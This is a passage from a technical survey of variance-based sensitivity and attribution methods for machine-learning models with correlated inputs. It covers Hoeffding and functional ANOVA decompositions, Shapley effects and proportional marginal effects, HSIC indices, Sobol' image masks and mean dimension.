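Bénard also applied TreeHFD to boosted trees trained on nine public data sets with 4 to 81 inputs. Terms for single inputs and pairs left between 0.1% and 3% of the ensembles' output variance unexplained. To check hierarchical orthogonality, Bénard calculated the highest correlation between an interaction term and the single-input terms of the same inputs. This was at most 0.07 for TreeHFD on the seven data sets with a reported value, and between 0.13 and 0.90 for TreeSHAP on eight. The TreeHFD terms also varied less between neighbouring data points. These results confirm that the estimates fit the model and meet the orthogonality condition, but the accuracy of each term can't be checked because the exact terms are unknown for real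 data.

On California house prices, the interaction between longitude and latitude accounts for 4% of the ensemble's variance according to TreeHFD and 16% according to TreeSHAP. The state runs diagonally from north-west to south-east, so the two coordinates are strongly correlated. Single-input terms can then account for much of what would otherwise be interaction, as in the product example.

TreeHFD needs access to the splits inside the trees, so it cannot decompose a neural network directly. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) applies TreeHFD to trees whose inputs are scores for visual concepts.

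### An explicit decomposition for binary inputs

For inputs that are either 0 or 1, the terms do have a formula. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, prove that each term is a constant multiple of

ψ_u(x) = ±1 / (2^|u| p_u(x_u))

Here p_u is the probability of the observed combination of the inputs in u. The sign is positive if an even number of those inputs equal 1 and negative otherwise. Dividing by p_u makes the condition hold. Averaging ψ_12 over X_1 with X_2 fixed cancels the probabilities and leaves one positive and one negative contribution of equal size. The constants come from a linear least-squares problem.

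The earlier exam example with the logical OR shows how this works. A student gets eight points for doing the homework, studying ten hours, or both, and the two activities have a correlation of 0.5. The formula gives these terms:

- The constant is 5.
- Each activity adds 2 points if the student does it and subtracts 2 if not.
- The pair term is +3 for students who do exactly one activity and −1 for those who do both or neither.

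The output variance is 15 and the pair term's variance is 3, so the interaction share is 0.2. Each activity has a structural share of 0.27 and a correlative share of 0.13, and all the shares sum to 1. The index obtained by subtraction was −0.2.

The formula also shows why strong correlation makes estimation hard. At a correlation of 0.99, only 0.5% of students do exactly one activity. In a class of 1,000, about five students would determine the whole interaction term.

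The theorem requires every combination of inputs to have a positive probability. Real binary data often violate this, especially after one-hot encoding, which replaces a category with indicators, exactly one of which equals 1. Many decompositions then satisfy the condition, and Ferrere and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted rule for choosing the best one. They choose one using a penalty that favours small and sparse coefficients. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) extends the approach to categorical inputs and includes a test in which X_3 always equals X_2. Any function of the inputs can then be written without X_3, so dividing the credit between X_2 and X_3 requires a convention.

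The 2025 paper's tests include neural networks on four data sets, where terms of order one or two reproduced 93%, 79%, 66% and 72% of the variance of the networks' outputs. The first data set contains each of the 8,192 possible combinations of its 13 binary inputs exactly once, so the inputs are independent and the method reduces to the classical decomposition. The other three contain only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so their decompositions are not unique. None of the four networks therefore tests the case the theorem was meant for, in which the inputs are dependent and the decomposition is unique.

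### Networks built from identifiable terms

A network can be built as a sum of terms from the start, rather than decomposed after training. Neural additive models do this with a small network for each input, and sometimes for each pair of inputs. Because the same function can be split into terms in more than one way, two training runs can produce similar predictions but different terms.

Park and colleagues designed ANOVA-TPNN to prevent this. Each single-input term is a weighted sum of sigmoid curves, each shifted to average zero over the input's distribution. The interaction terms are sums of products of such curves, so they average to zero over each of their inputs. On nine data sets, the version with pair interactions produced terms that varied less between training runs than those of two earlier designs, with instability scores of 0.026 to 0.053, compared with 0.038 to 0.089.

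The averages are taken over one input at a time, using each input's own distribution or a uniform one, so the uniqueness theorem holds for the product distribution, not the joint distribution. If an ANOVA-TPNN learned the function X_1X_2 from centred inputs, it would assign all of the output variance to the interaction at any correlation, whereas the generalised Hoeffding decomposition would assign only 1.1% to the interaction at r = 0.9. On correlated data, an interaction term may also be correlated with the single-input terms of the same inputs, in which case the variances of the terms no longer sum to the output variance. For example, the covariance between the two parts of X_1² + X_1X_2 is 2r when the inputs are standard normal.

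*Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian version that learns which inputs each term contains. Its search can copy an existing term and add one more input, so it can reach higher-order interactions without listing them all. The uniqueness theorem is again stated with respect to the product of the inputs' marginal distributions. *SCAN* (2026), a newer network in this family, also selects higher-order terms without listing the candidates in advance, but does so during ordinary mini-batch training.

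Other designs restrict which terms can appear. GAMI-Net, a network with pair interactions, includes an interaction only if its inputs also have single-input terms. Bénard notes that GAMI-Net would miss the product X_3X_4 entirely if X_3 and X_4 were independent, because neither would have a single-input term.

Even if a decomposition has unique terms for a given function, the training data may not determine a unique function, since networks that use near-duplicate inputs differently can fit the data almost equally well.

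### Decomposing a network that is already trained

An arbitrary trained network has no tree splits or ready-made terms to use, so the most direct option is the estimator in the later paper by Ferrere and colleagues, *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, which extends the binary formula to continuous inputs. For each set of inputs, the estimator multiplies polynomials in those inputs and divides the product by their joint density. The analyst then fits the coefficients to the network's outputs by least squares. If the decomposition stops at pairs, this requires only the densities of single inputs and pairs, which are much easier to estimate than the joint density of all inputs.

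The underlying theorem assumes that the joint density stays above a positive constant throughout a box. Strong correlation makes that constant very small, and dividing by a small density gives a few unusual data points great influence. The paper presents the estimator as a proof of concept and leaves its convergence rate to later work.

The other option is to train boosted trees as a surrogate that imitates the network's outputs, then apply TreeHFD to the trees. Patinier and colleagues tested this procedure on causal forests, which estimate how a treatment's effect differs between people and which TreeHFD also cannot decompose directly. In their hardest simulation, the treatment effect was half the product of two inputs, and all 20 inputs had pairwise correlations of 0.5. The surrogate reproduced 98% of the variance of the forest's predictions, but its estimated interaction term explained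 only 35% of the variance of the exact term, compared with 40% for a method that decomposes a modified version of the forest without a surrogate. Most of the shortfall came from the forest, which explained only 61% of the variance of the treatment effect.

A surrogate that reproduces 98% of a network's variance can still miss the term of interest, because that term may be smaller than the missing 2%. For X_1X_2 at r = 0.9, an additive surrogate would reproduce 98.9% of the variance and miss the interaction completely.

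Correlation also magnifies errors in the single-input terms. Suppose the surrogate's term for X_1 is too high by aX_1 and its term for X_2 is too low by aX_2. The overall error has variance 2a²(1 − r), while the error in each term has variance a². At r = 0.9, the error variance of each term is five times that of the overall error, so a surrogate that leaves 2% of the output variance unexplained can have an error variance in each term equal to 10% of the output variance. At r = 0.99 the factor is 50, and the same surrogate can have an error variance in each term as large as the output variance.

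TreeHFD gives no terms to inputs that the trees never split on, but this guarantee applies to the boosted-tree surrogate and not to the network. For example, if the network's output is simply X_1, the surrogate may still split on X_2 wherever the two inputs agree closely enough. This moves part of the effect of X_1 to X_2, which then receives a term although the network never uses it. The analyst can detect this by changing X_2 alone and rerunning the original network.

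## Grouping, Shapley effects and other measures for correlated inputs

Splitting a trained network into terms is difficult when its inputs are strongly correlated. Several other measures divide up the output variance without splitting the network first. The simplest of them does not separate correlated inputs.

### Treating correlated inputs as a block

Jacques, Lavergne and Devictor (2006), in *Sensitivity analysis in presence of model uncertainty and correlated inputs*, proposed computing indices for groups of inputs. Inputs in the Hoeffding decomposition can be vectors, so a block of correlated inputs can count as one input. If the blocks are independent, the classical theory applies to them exactly, so the block indices are never negative and sum to 1. Two blocks then have an interaction index above zero only if their effects on the function's output are not additive.

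Suppose Y = X_1 + X_2X_3 with standard normal inputs, where X_1 and X_3 have correlation r and X_2 is independent of both. When indices are computed for single inputs, X_1 and X_2 have a spurious interaction index of r²/2. When X_1 and X_3 are grouped into one block, the block alone explains half of the variance, X_2 alone explains none, and the interaction between the block and X_2 explains the other half, regardless of r.

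Pick-freeze also works for independent blocks. Swapping all the columns of a block together preserves the dependence inside it, so a hybrid row has the same distribution as an original row. With k blocks and N rows, the method takes N(k + 2) model runs.

A block index gives no information about the individual inputs inside the block. If X_1 and X_2 form a single block, the models X_1 + X_2, X_1X_2 and 10X_1 − 9X_2 all have a block index of 1. Iooss and Prieur object to grouping because an analyst may need indices for individual inputs.

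Many data sets can't be divided into independent blocks. In a time series where each reading is correlated with the next, all the readings belong to one block, even though the first and last may be almost unrelated. If the series is cut into smaller blocks anyway, the correlation left between them causes the same problem as correlation between single inputs, on a smaller scale. Suppose a network adds two block totals with equal variances and a correlation of 0.1, and each block helps to predict the other only through its total. The two blocks then have an interaction index of −0.1, although the network only adds them.

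Uncorrelated inputs can still be dependent, so zero correlation is not enough to justify dividing inputs into blocks. For example, a standard normal input and its square are uncorrelated, although the first determines the second. For groups that remain dependent, *Non-parametric methods for global sensitivity analysis of model output with dependent inputs* presents indices that separate a group's independent contribution from the part it shares with other inputs.

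### The Shapley effect

Shapley effects divide the variance among single inputs, even when all of them are correlated. The rule comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, credit Owen with applying it to output variance in 2014, for independent inputs, and Song, Nelson and Staum with advocating it for dependent inputs in 2016. The calculation works as follows:

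1. Put the inputs in some order and start with none of them known.
2. Reveal them one at a time, and record how much each one raises the closed index of the known set.
3. Repeat this for every possible order. The Shapley effect of input i is its average gain.

Many orders share the same set u of inputs before i, which gives the formula

Sh_i = Σ [|u|! (d − |u| − 1)! / d!] × (closed index of u and i together − closed index of u)

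where the sum runs over all sets u that do not contain i. An extra input never reduces the variance one can predict, so no gain is negative. In any single order, the closed index rises from 0 to 1, so the gains add up to 1, and so do their averages. Neither argument uses independence.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms. The shares must add up to the total, inputs that always contribute equally must receive equal shares, and an input that adds nothing to any set must receive zero. The fourth axiom requires an input's share in the sum of two games to equal the sum of its shares in each. This axiom is less compelling here, because the predictable variance of the sum of two networks is generally not the sum of their predictable variances. In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove that, for networks with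 several outputs, the axioms require a separate attribution for each output.

With two inputs there are only two orders. Input 1 gains S_1 if it comes first and 1 − S_2, which is T_1, if it comes second. Hence

Sh_1 = (S_1 + T_1)/2

For X_1 + X_2 with equal variances and correlation r, S_1 is (1 + r)/2 and T_1 is (1 − r)/2. With two inputs, the Shapley effect is the average of these two indices, so it is 0.5 for each input at every correlation. In the earlier example of ten similar sensors, each sensor has a Shapley effect of 0.1 by symmetry but a total-order index of only 0.0012.

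Shapley effects also exist when some combinations of inputs are impossible. Owen and Prieur give the example of sea turtles, where one input records whether a turtle is bearing eggs and the other whether it is male. Suppose a quarter of the turtles bear eggs and half are male, and the output is 1 for both groups and 0 for the remaining females. The first-order indices are 0.11 for eggs and 0.33 for sex, and the Shapley effects are 0.39 and 0.61.

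If two inputs determine each other exactly, they have equal Shapley effects, because learning either one gives the same information. The effects need not move steadily towards equality as the correlation strengthens. For an output of exp(2X_1 + X_2) with standard normal inputs of correlation r, Owen and Prieur's formula gives X_1 an effect of 0.68 at r = 0, 0.71 at r = 0.5, 0.68 at r = 0.9 and 0.53 at r = 0.99.

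### When the effect lies between S_i and T_i

With independent inputs, the Shapley effect splits each interaction index equally among the inputs involved, so it is at least S_i and at most T_i. Iooss and Prieur looked for the same "sandwich effect" in dependent inputs, where S_i may exceed T_i. It always holds with two inputs, because the Shapley effect is the midpoint of S_i and T_i. It also holds for functions of the form g(X_1, X_2) + h(X_3), provided that X_3 is independent of X_1 and X_2.

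Their counterexample is Y = X_1 + X_2X_3, with X_1 and X_3 correlated as before. For standard normal inputs, the indices of X_3 are

S_3 = r²/2, T_3 = (1 − r²)/2, Sh_3 = (3 + r²)/12

The Shapley effect is larger than both Sobol' indices when r² is between 3/7 and 3/5, or equivalently when |r| is between about 0.65 and 0.77. The gains at r² = 0.5 show why this happens.

| Inputs already known | Gain from learning X_3 | Weight |
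|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| X_1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| X_2 | 0.75 | 1/6 |
| X_1 and X_2 | 0.25 | 1/3 |

S_3 and T_3 are the gains from learning X_3 first and last, and both are 0.25. The weighted average is 0.29 because X_3 is especially informative when X_2 is known and X_1 is not. In that case, learning X_3 determines the product X_2X_3 and also helps to predict X_1.

In this example, X_2 and X_3 have the same Shapley effect, (3 + r²)/12. X_2 is independent of the other two inputs, but its effect still rises from 0.25 to 0.33 as their correlation r increases from 0 towards 1.

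### Credit for an input that the network ignores

If Y = X_1 and an unused input X_2 has correlation r with X_1, the Shapley effects of X_1 and X_2 are 1 − r²/2 and r²/2. At r = 0.9, the unused input receives 0.405. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) call this "Shapley's joke" in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*.

Statisticians who study linear regression have long wanted importance measures to satisfy an exclusion property, under which an input with a coefficient of zero has zero importance. Shapley effects violate this property because an input the network doesn't use can still have a positive effect if it is correlated with inputs the network does use. An analyst who sees only an effect of 0.405 therefore cannot tell whether the network uses the input. Some researchers treat this as a defect for anyone who wants to know which inputs a model uses.

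Redundant inputs make the problem worse. Cho and Joseph consider a function that adds two of p perfectly correlated inputs. Each input has a Shapley effect of 1/p, so with ten inputs, the eight unused ones receive 80% of the variance. An input with a tiny coefficient can also receive a substantial share. In X_1 + X_2 + 0.001X_3, where X_3 has a correlation of 0.9 with X_1 and X_2 is independent, X_3 has a Shapley effect of 0.2028.

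Owen and Prieur defend giving equal credit to inputs that determine each other. In their example, the function is 10⁶X_1 + X_2, with X_1 = 10⁶X_2. X_1 has a much larger coefficient and variance, but either input alone determines the output. When the correlation is imperfect, an input the function doesn't use may still predict much of the output's variance. For example, if Y = X_1 and the inputs have correlation r = 0.9, X_2 predicts 81% of the variance of Y.

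Herin and colleagues accept that such information can help in choosing what to measure. It can also matter in a fairness analysis, where the concern may be that an output varies with a protected attribute through a correlated input. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) likewise values a set of inputs by the output variance those inputs can predict.

The credit therefore correctly reflects shared information, but it is not evidence that the network uses X_2. If the correlation is imperfect, T_2 = 0 shows that the network ignores X_2.

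Iooss and Prieur argue that a Shapley effect near zero rules out a significant contribution, whether through interaction or dependence. The formula supports this only if "near zero" means small compared with 1/d. S_i and T_i each have a weight of 1/d in the average and the other gains are not negative, so neither index can exceed d times the Shapley effect. With 1,000 near-identical inputs, however, each has a Shapley effect of about 0.001 even if each one alone predicts almost the whole output.

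### Proportional marginal effects

Herin and colleagues' answer to the unused-input problem is the proportional marginal effect (PME). It is also an average of gains over all orders, but it builds up total-order indices instead of closed indices and gives the orders unequal weights. The weight of an order is proportional to 1 divided by the product of the total-order indices of its first input, its first two inputs, and so on. With two inputs this reduces to

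PME_1 = T_1/(T_1 + T_2)

Like Shapley effects, PMEs are non-negative and sum to 1. For Y = X_1, the PMEs of X_1 and X_2 are 1 and 0 unless the two inputs are perfectly correlated. More generally, Herin and colleagues prove that if no input is an exact function of the others, every input in the largest unused set receives zero and every other input receives a positive share. In Cho and Joseph's example with the coefficient of 0.001, the PME of X_3 is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷.

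When inputs are near-duplicates, PMEs also assign more importance to the one with the larger coefficient. Herin and colleagues study the model X_1 + 10X_2 + X_3 with standard normal inputs, where X_2 and X_3 are correlated. At a correlation of 0.99, their formulas give X_2 and X_3 Shapley effects of 0.50 and 0.49, but PMEs of 0.98 and 0.01.

At perfect correlation, an unused input no longer has a PME of exactly 0. If X_1 and X_2 are equal and Y = X_1, both total-order indices are 0, and Herin and colleagues' extension of the rule to such cases changes the PMEs abruptly from 1 and 0 to 0.5 each. Just below perfect correlation, the PMEs are well defined but hard to estimate, because they depend on ratios of very small numbers. For Y = X_1 at r = 0.99, T_1 is 0.02 and T_2 is 0. If sampling error produces an estimate of 0.01 for T_2, X_2 appears to have a PME of one third.

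PMEs also differ from Shapley effects when the inputs are independent. For Y = X_1 + X_1X_2, the Shapley effects are 0.75 and 0.25, while the PMEs are 0.67 and 0.33. The Shapley effects move towards 0.5 each as the correlation grows, but the PMEs stay the same.

Herin and colleagues estimated both measures from 2,000 data points for a model of a robot arm with four segments. The inputs were the segments' lengths and angles. The lengths were strongly dependent on one another, as were the angles. The choice of rule changed the ranking of the inputs.

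| Input | Shapley effect | PME |
|---|---|---|
| Length 1 | 35.4% | 48.0% |
| Length 2 | 18.2% | 12.1% |
| Angle 2 | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| Length 3 | 9.0% | 4.2% |

The model uses every input, so neither ranking can be used to check the other. The rankings differ because the two rules divide shared variance differently, and the data don't determine which division is right.

Cho and Joseph's own measure, PRIME, first selects the inputs that matter for prediction and then computes PMEs for those alone. It addresses two limitations they see in the PME, its heavy computation and its restriction to models without noise. Only the computation matters for a fixed network, because its output has no noise.

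### Why one number per input cannot reveal interactions

Monteiro and colleagues say that Shapley effects cannot separate pure interaction from dependence. The three functions below, with standard normal inputs, all have the same Shapley effects.

| Function | Correlation | Role of X_2 | Shapley effects | PMEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 | 0.9 | Unused | 0.595, 0.405 | 1, 0 |
| 10X_1 − 9X_2 | 0.9 | Added, no interaction | 0.595, 0.405 | 0.55, 0.45 |
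| X_1 + 2.06X_1X_2 | 0 | Interaction only | 0.595, 0.405 | 0.55, 0.45 |

PMEs identify the unused input in the first row, but they do not distinguish the additive function in the second row from the interaction in the third.

With independent inputs, an input's Shapley effect includes an equal share of each interaction involving that input. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* points out that nobody can verify this interpretation for dependent inputs, because there is no single agreed way to decompose the variance into individual and interaction effects.

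Shapley–Owen effects extend the method to sets of inputs, but they don't solve the problem. For a function of two inputs, the Shapley–Owen effect of the pair is the interaction index S_12, which equals −r for the sum X_1 + X_2.

### What the effects cost to estimate

Exact Shapley effects for d inputs require the closed index of all 2^d − 1 sets of inputs, which is more than a million sets for twenty inputs. Proportional marginal effects can be computed from the same estimates without further model runs. In a test with four inputs, Herin and colleagues used 2,000 outer and 300 inner samples, or 600,000 model runs for each set.

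Song, Nelson and Staum proposed sampling random orders instead of using all of them. Their algorithm needs only a rough estimate of each gain, based on as few as three model runs, because the errors average out over many orders. Iooss and Prieur still used 730,000 runs for a function with three inputs. They recommend the random version for large numbers of inputs, but warn that it does not also produce accurate Sobol' indices.

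A fast approximation can replace a slow model. Iooss and Prieur fitted Gaussian processes, a flexible kind of regression, to 50, 100 and 200 runs of a standard test function with correlated inputs. The approximations explained 78%, 88% and 98% of the output variance, respectively. The approximation from 200 runs gave satisfactory Shapley effects, but precision fell quickly as the fit worsened.

Most neural networks are fast enough to make this step unnecessary. It is harder to sample some inputs from their conditional distribution given the others, which the calculation requires for every set of inputs it uses. Herin and colleagues avoided this in the robot-arm example by using each data point's six nearest neighbours in place of conditional samples, but close neighbours are scarce when a set contains many inputs.

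*Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (2026) uses Markov chains, which approach the required distribution through random steps. Stopping a chain early normally biases the result, and the method removes this bias by running pairs of chains until they meet.

Cho and Joseph reduce the number of sets instead. If their selection step keeps 5 of 20 inputs, the final calculation covers 32 sets rather than about a million. They prove that keeping a few unnecessary inputs does not change the exact PMEs, as long as there is a unique smallest set of inputs that predicts as well as all of them. This condition fails when the inputs include two identical copies of a useful input.

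Some software saves computation by assuming that inputs are independent. Bennett's *ShapleyX* presents a Python package that fits a sum of polynomial terms to a data set and calculates Shapley effects from the coefficients. With 256 runs of a function of six independent inputs, the package estimated the largest effect as 0.360, close to the true value of 0.347. Bennett recommends it for correlated inputs, but its formula splits each interaction equally among its inputs, which is valid only when the inputs are independent. Bennett leaves direct modelling of dependence to future work.

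### Replacing variance with a measure of dependence

All these measures describe how well the inputs predict the output's mean, but an input can also change the spread or shape of the output's distribution. For example, if X_1 and X_2 are independent and standard normal, learning X_1 does not change the expected value of X_1X_2, so S_1 is zero. But a large X_1 makes extreme outputs far more likely.

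In *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models*, Larsen and Alexanderian (2026) replace predictable variance with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC measures the distance between the joint distribution of the inputs and output and the distribution they would have if the inputs were independent of the output. It uses kernels, which are functions that score how similar two values are. Roughly, HSIC is large if data points with similar inputs also tend to have similar outputs. With suitable kernels, such as Gaussian ones, it is zero only if the inputs and output are independent.

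The first-order HSIC index of X_i is the HSIC between X_i and Y divided by the HSIC between all the inputs and Y. The total index is 1 minus the same ratio computed for all inputs except X_i. These indices work as shares only if adding an input to a set never lowers the set's HSIC with Y, which ordinary Gaussian kernels do not guarantee.

Larsen and Alexanderian solve the problem by building kernels that include a constant. If the kernel for each input is 1 + k_i, the kernel for a pair is

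(1 + k_1)(1 + k_2) = 1 + k_1 + k_2 + k_1k_2

The constant contributes nothing to HSIC, and each of the other three terms contributes a non-negative amount. A set includes all the terms of its subsets, so its HSIC is at least as large as theirs. This holds whether or not the inputs are dependent.

In the same expansion, the total HSIC index of X_2 includes the k_2 term, which is the first-order index of X_2, so the total index can never be smaller than the first-order index. If Y = X_1 and X_2 is correlated with X_1, then X_2 and Y are dependent, and both HSIC indices of X_2 are positive even though Y does not use X_2. The ordinary total-order index T_2 is zero. HSIC indices detect more kinds of influence than variance-based ones, but with correlated inputs, a positive total HSIC index is not evidence that the network uses the input.

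The k_1k_2 term also does not isolate interaction. If Y = X_1 and the inputs are correlated, the term is generally positive even though the function has only one active input. The index values also depend on the choice of kernel. Larsen and Alexanderian tested the indices on models with nonlinear relationships, correlated inputs and function-valued outputs, but left estimation for high-dimensional inputs to future work.

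## Images, text and other inputs with many dimensions

A function of d inputs has 2^d − 1 variance terms, so each extra input roughly doubles their number. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels and so more than 10^236 terms, as Hoyt and Owen note in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020). Even the terms for pairs of inputs soon become too many to report. The last column of the table below gives the number of network runs that pick-freeze needs to estimate all first-order and total-order indices with only 32 rows.

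| Inputs | Number | Pairs | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells of an 11 × 11 grid | 121 | 7,260 | 3,936 |
| Pixels of an MNIST digit | 784 | 306,936 | 25,152 |
| Values in a 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | 11.3 billion | 4.8 million |

Neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, so swapping one pixel between two photographs usually produces an image that no camera would record. Researchers have therefore used other inputs, such as fading levels, principal components or concept scores, and the meaning of an interaction depends on which inputs they choose.

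### Random masks over one image

The mask method of Fel and colleagues explains a classifier's score for one image at a time. Its inputs are 121 fading levels, one for each cell of an 11 × 11 grid:

1. Draw two sets of 32 masks. Each mask consists of 121 independent numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Make the pick-freeze hybrids by swapping one cell's number between the two sets. With the original masks, this gives 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 masks.
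3. Apply each mask to the image. A pixel with value x in a cell with mask value m becomes mx + (1 − m)μ, where μ is a fixed fill-in value such as black.
4. Run the network on every masked image and record its score for the class of interest.
5. Use Jansen's estimator to turn the differences between scores into a total-order index for each cell, and display the indices as a heat map.

In 2021 the method compared well with the alternatives. The pointing game measures how often the heat map's highest point falls inside a box around the object. The deletion test turns pixels grey in order of importance and tracks the class score, so a lower result is better. The table compares the method with RISE, which averages thousands of random on-off masks, and Grad-CAM, which needs access to the network's internal activations and gradients.

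| Test | Sobol' masks | RISE | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, VOC photographs, ResNet50 | 89.6% | 86.4% | 90.4% |
| Pointing game, COCO photographs, ResNet50 | 57.3% | 54.7% | 57.3% |
| Deletion, ResNet50V2 | 0.121 | 0.127 | 0.141 |
| Deletion, VGG16 | 0.109 | 0.121 | 0.118 |
| Seconds per image | 6.4 | 13.2 | 0.015 |

Always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.6% on VOC. In the deletion test, Integrated Gradients did better than the Sobol' masks on three of four networks.

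For text, a mask keeps a word if its number is above 0.5 and removes it otherwise. Fel and colleagues tested this on film reviews by deleting up to 20 words in order of importance. For the language model BERT, the total-order index scored 0.662 (lower is better), compared with 0.682 to 0.689 for the gradient methods. Ranking words by removing them one at a time did much better, at 0.531.

None of these tests shows how a network responds to natural variation between photographs. The deletion test replaces pixels with grey, which is nearly the same change as the masks make. The pointing game assumes that networks rely on the same regions as people do, which Fel and colleagues think is probably wrong.

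### What an interaction between masks means

Once the image is fixed, the score depends only on the mask. The 121 mask values are independent, so the Hoeffding decomposition applies exactly, and the indices are non-negative and sum to 1. However, these indices measure only the variance in the score caused by masking that one image, and the calculation uses no information about how pixels vary together in the data.

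Suppose an image has two cells with values x_1 and x_2, the network computes their product, and the fill-in value is 0. The masked output is x_1x_2m_1m_2. With uniform mask values m_1 and m_2, each first-order index is 3/7 and the interaction index is 1/7. These indices are the same for every image in which neither cell is 0, whatever the correlation in the data. For standard normal inputs with a correlation of 0.9, the unmasked product x_1x_2 has an interaction index of −0.79 under the joint distribution and 1 under the product distribution.

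Masks avoid the false interactions that correlation produces. If the network computes 10X_1 − 9X_2 and both cells have the same non-zero value, the indices are 0.55 and 0.45, with no interaction. These indices also differ from those of a network that computes X_1, although the two networks give the same output whenever the cells are equal.

When T_i is much larger than S_i, the effect of fading cell i depends on how faded the other cells are. Fel and colleagues give the example of a lynx whose ear tips matter only when an eye is present. This describes how the network responds to partly erased pictures of that lynx, not how ear tips and eyes vary together across photographs. Averaging the indices over many images would not show how they vary together either.

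### The fill-in value

The fill-in value can change the result as much as the network does. The table shows the product of two cells, each with the value 1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Fill-in value | First-order index of each cell | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 1 | undefined | undefined |

In the last row, fading changes nothing because the cells already have the fill-in value. More generally, a black region has a total-order index of zero when the fill-in is black, even if the network relies on that region being black. Running the method with two very different fill-in values would reveal such regions.

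Blurring a region instead keeps its average colour and removes its detail. The index then measures how much the network relies on detail, so it may be small for a large patch of uniform colour even if the network relies on that patch.

The distribution of the masks also affects the results. In the text experiment, the default threshold removes half of the words on average, and Fel and colleagues found that this often removed words critical to the decision. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05, which removes only one word in 20, improved the BERT score to 0.527 with the same network and reviews.

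### What later work has built on the method

The mask method is now part of Xplique, an open-source explanation library. Its *Sobol Attribution Method* page describes an implementation that returns only total-order indices. The page recommends grids of 7 to 11 cells per side and 16, 32 or 64 rows, and calls more rows "useless". That advice suits a heat map, where the order of the cells matters most. But with 32 rows, each index is estimated from only 32 squared differences, so its value is imprecise.

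Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, cite Fel and colleagues but replace the grid with a few changes to the whole image. They took one photograph of a weld seam and varied its brightness, rotation and tilt independently, 1,000 times. They then fitted a polynomial to the log-odds of a ResNet18 classifier's output and calculated the indices from its coefficients. With three inputs there are only seven indices, so they could report them all:

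| Changes | Index |
|---|---|
| Tilt | 0.370 |
| Brightness | 0.171 |
| Rotation | 0.110 |
| Brightness and tilt | 0.162 |
| Rotation and tilt | 0.096 |
| Brightness and rotation | 0.030 |
| All three | 0.061 |

Interactions account for 35% of the variance. In a second test, on a classifier that checks car emblems in BMW factories, the researchers took 100 photographs while physically varying the lighting and the emblem's angle. The interaction between the two had an index of 0.40, larger than either first-order index. The researchers set lighting and angle independently, so the indices would not describe a factory where the two were correlated, for example because emblems were tilted more often on the night shift.

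### Mean dimension

The mean dimension summarises interactions without listing them. It is the variance-weighted average number of inputs per term, and it ranges from 1 for an additive function to d for a single d-way interaction. With independent inputs, it equals the sum of the total-order indices, so estimating it for an MNIST classifier takes 784 indices rather than 10^236.

Hoyt and Owen trained a convolutional network that classified 98.5% of test digits correctly and estimated the mean dimension of each of its ten outputs. They drew the pixels independently from 13 different distributions. One made each pixel randomly black or white, and another made it a random shade of grey. The other 11 drew each pixel from the values it takes in real images, either of all digits or of one particular digit. The estimates used one or two million rows, with about 785 network runs per row.

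Before softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities, every mean dimension was between 1.35 and 1.92. Terms with 100 or more pixels therefore account for less than 1% of the variance, because if their share were p, the mean dimension would be at least 1 + 99p. A mean dimension of 1.35 implies that single-pixel terms account for at least 65% of the variance.

After softmax, the estimates of mean dimension mostly ranged from 2.8 to 36. Two estimates for the digit 1 were 936 and 4,109, which are impossible because mean dimension cannot exceed the number of inputs, 784. Hoyt and Owen attribute these two to the output's tiny variance under the two artificial distributions, since the estimate divides by that variance. They attribute the general increase to the exponential in softmax, which turns sums into products. For example, the sum of ten independent standard normal inputs has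 a mean dimension of 1, while the exponential of that sum has a mean dimension of 6.3. Whether a network appears to use high-order interactions can therefore depend on whether the analyst studies its output before or after softmax.

Hoyt and Owen got similar results before softmax with 13 distributions, which they find reassuring. But all 13 make the pixels independent, and Hoyt and Owen acknowledge that real images lie on or near a very small part of the space of possible images. The agreement shows that the result does not depend much on the distribution of individual pixels, but not what the mean dimension would be for real handwriting, where mean dimension needs a new definition.

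### Whether uncorrelated components are independent

The row-swapping estimator of Hahn and colleagues is accurate when inputs are independent. For a network trained on a test function with a mean dimension of 1.24, it gave 1.241. With correlated inputs, the estimator returns shuffled total indices, so correlated pixels require another approach.

Their remedy uses principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the pixels with the same number of weighted sums that are uncorrelated across the data set. They add a layer in front of the trained network to convert these components back into pixels, so the extended network returns the same output for an image's components as the original network does for the image. The analyst then swaps one component at a time between images, without retraining the network.

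On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the estimates rose with the size of the network. The estimate was 2.97 for LeNet-5, a small early design, 5.55 for DenseNet-121 and 7.91 for ResNet-101. Among ResNets, it rose from 6.14 with 18 layers to 8.06 with 101, but was 7.80 with 152. The output in these tests was the negative log-probability of the correct class, so the values are not comparable with those for the digit classifier.

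Calling these numbers mean dimensions assumes that uncorrelated components are independent. This holds for jointly normal data, but photographs are not jointly normal. In a high-contrast photograph, many components are large at once. Let Z_1 and Z_2 have independent random signs but a common size, either 1 or 3 with equal probability. They are uncorrelated but not independent, because each determines the size of the other. The function Z_1² + Z_2² has no interaction, and its shuffled total indices are 0.25 each. These sum to 0.5, but a mean dimension must be at least 1.

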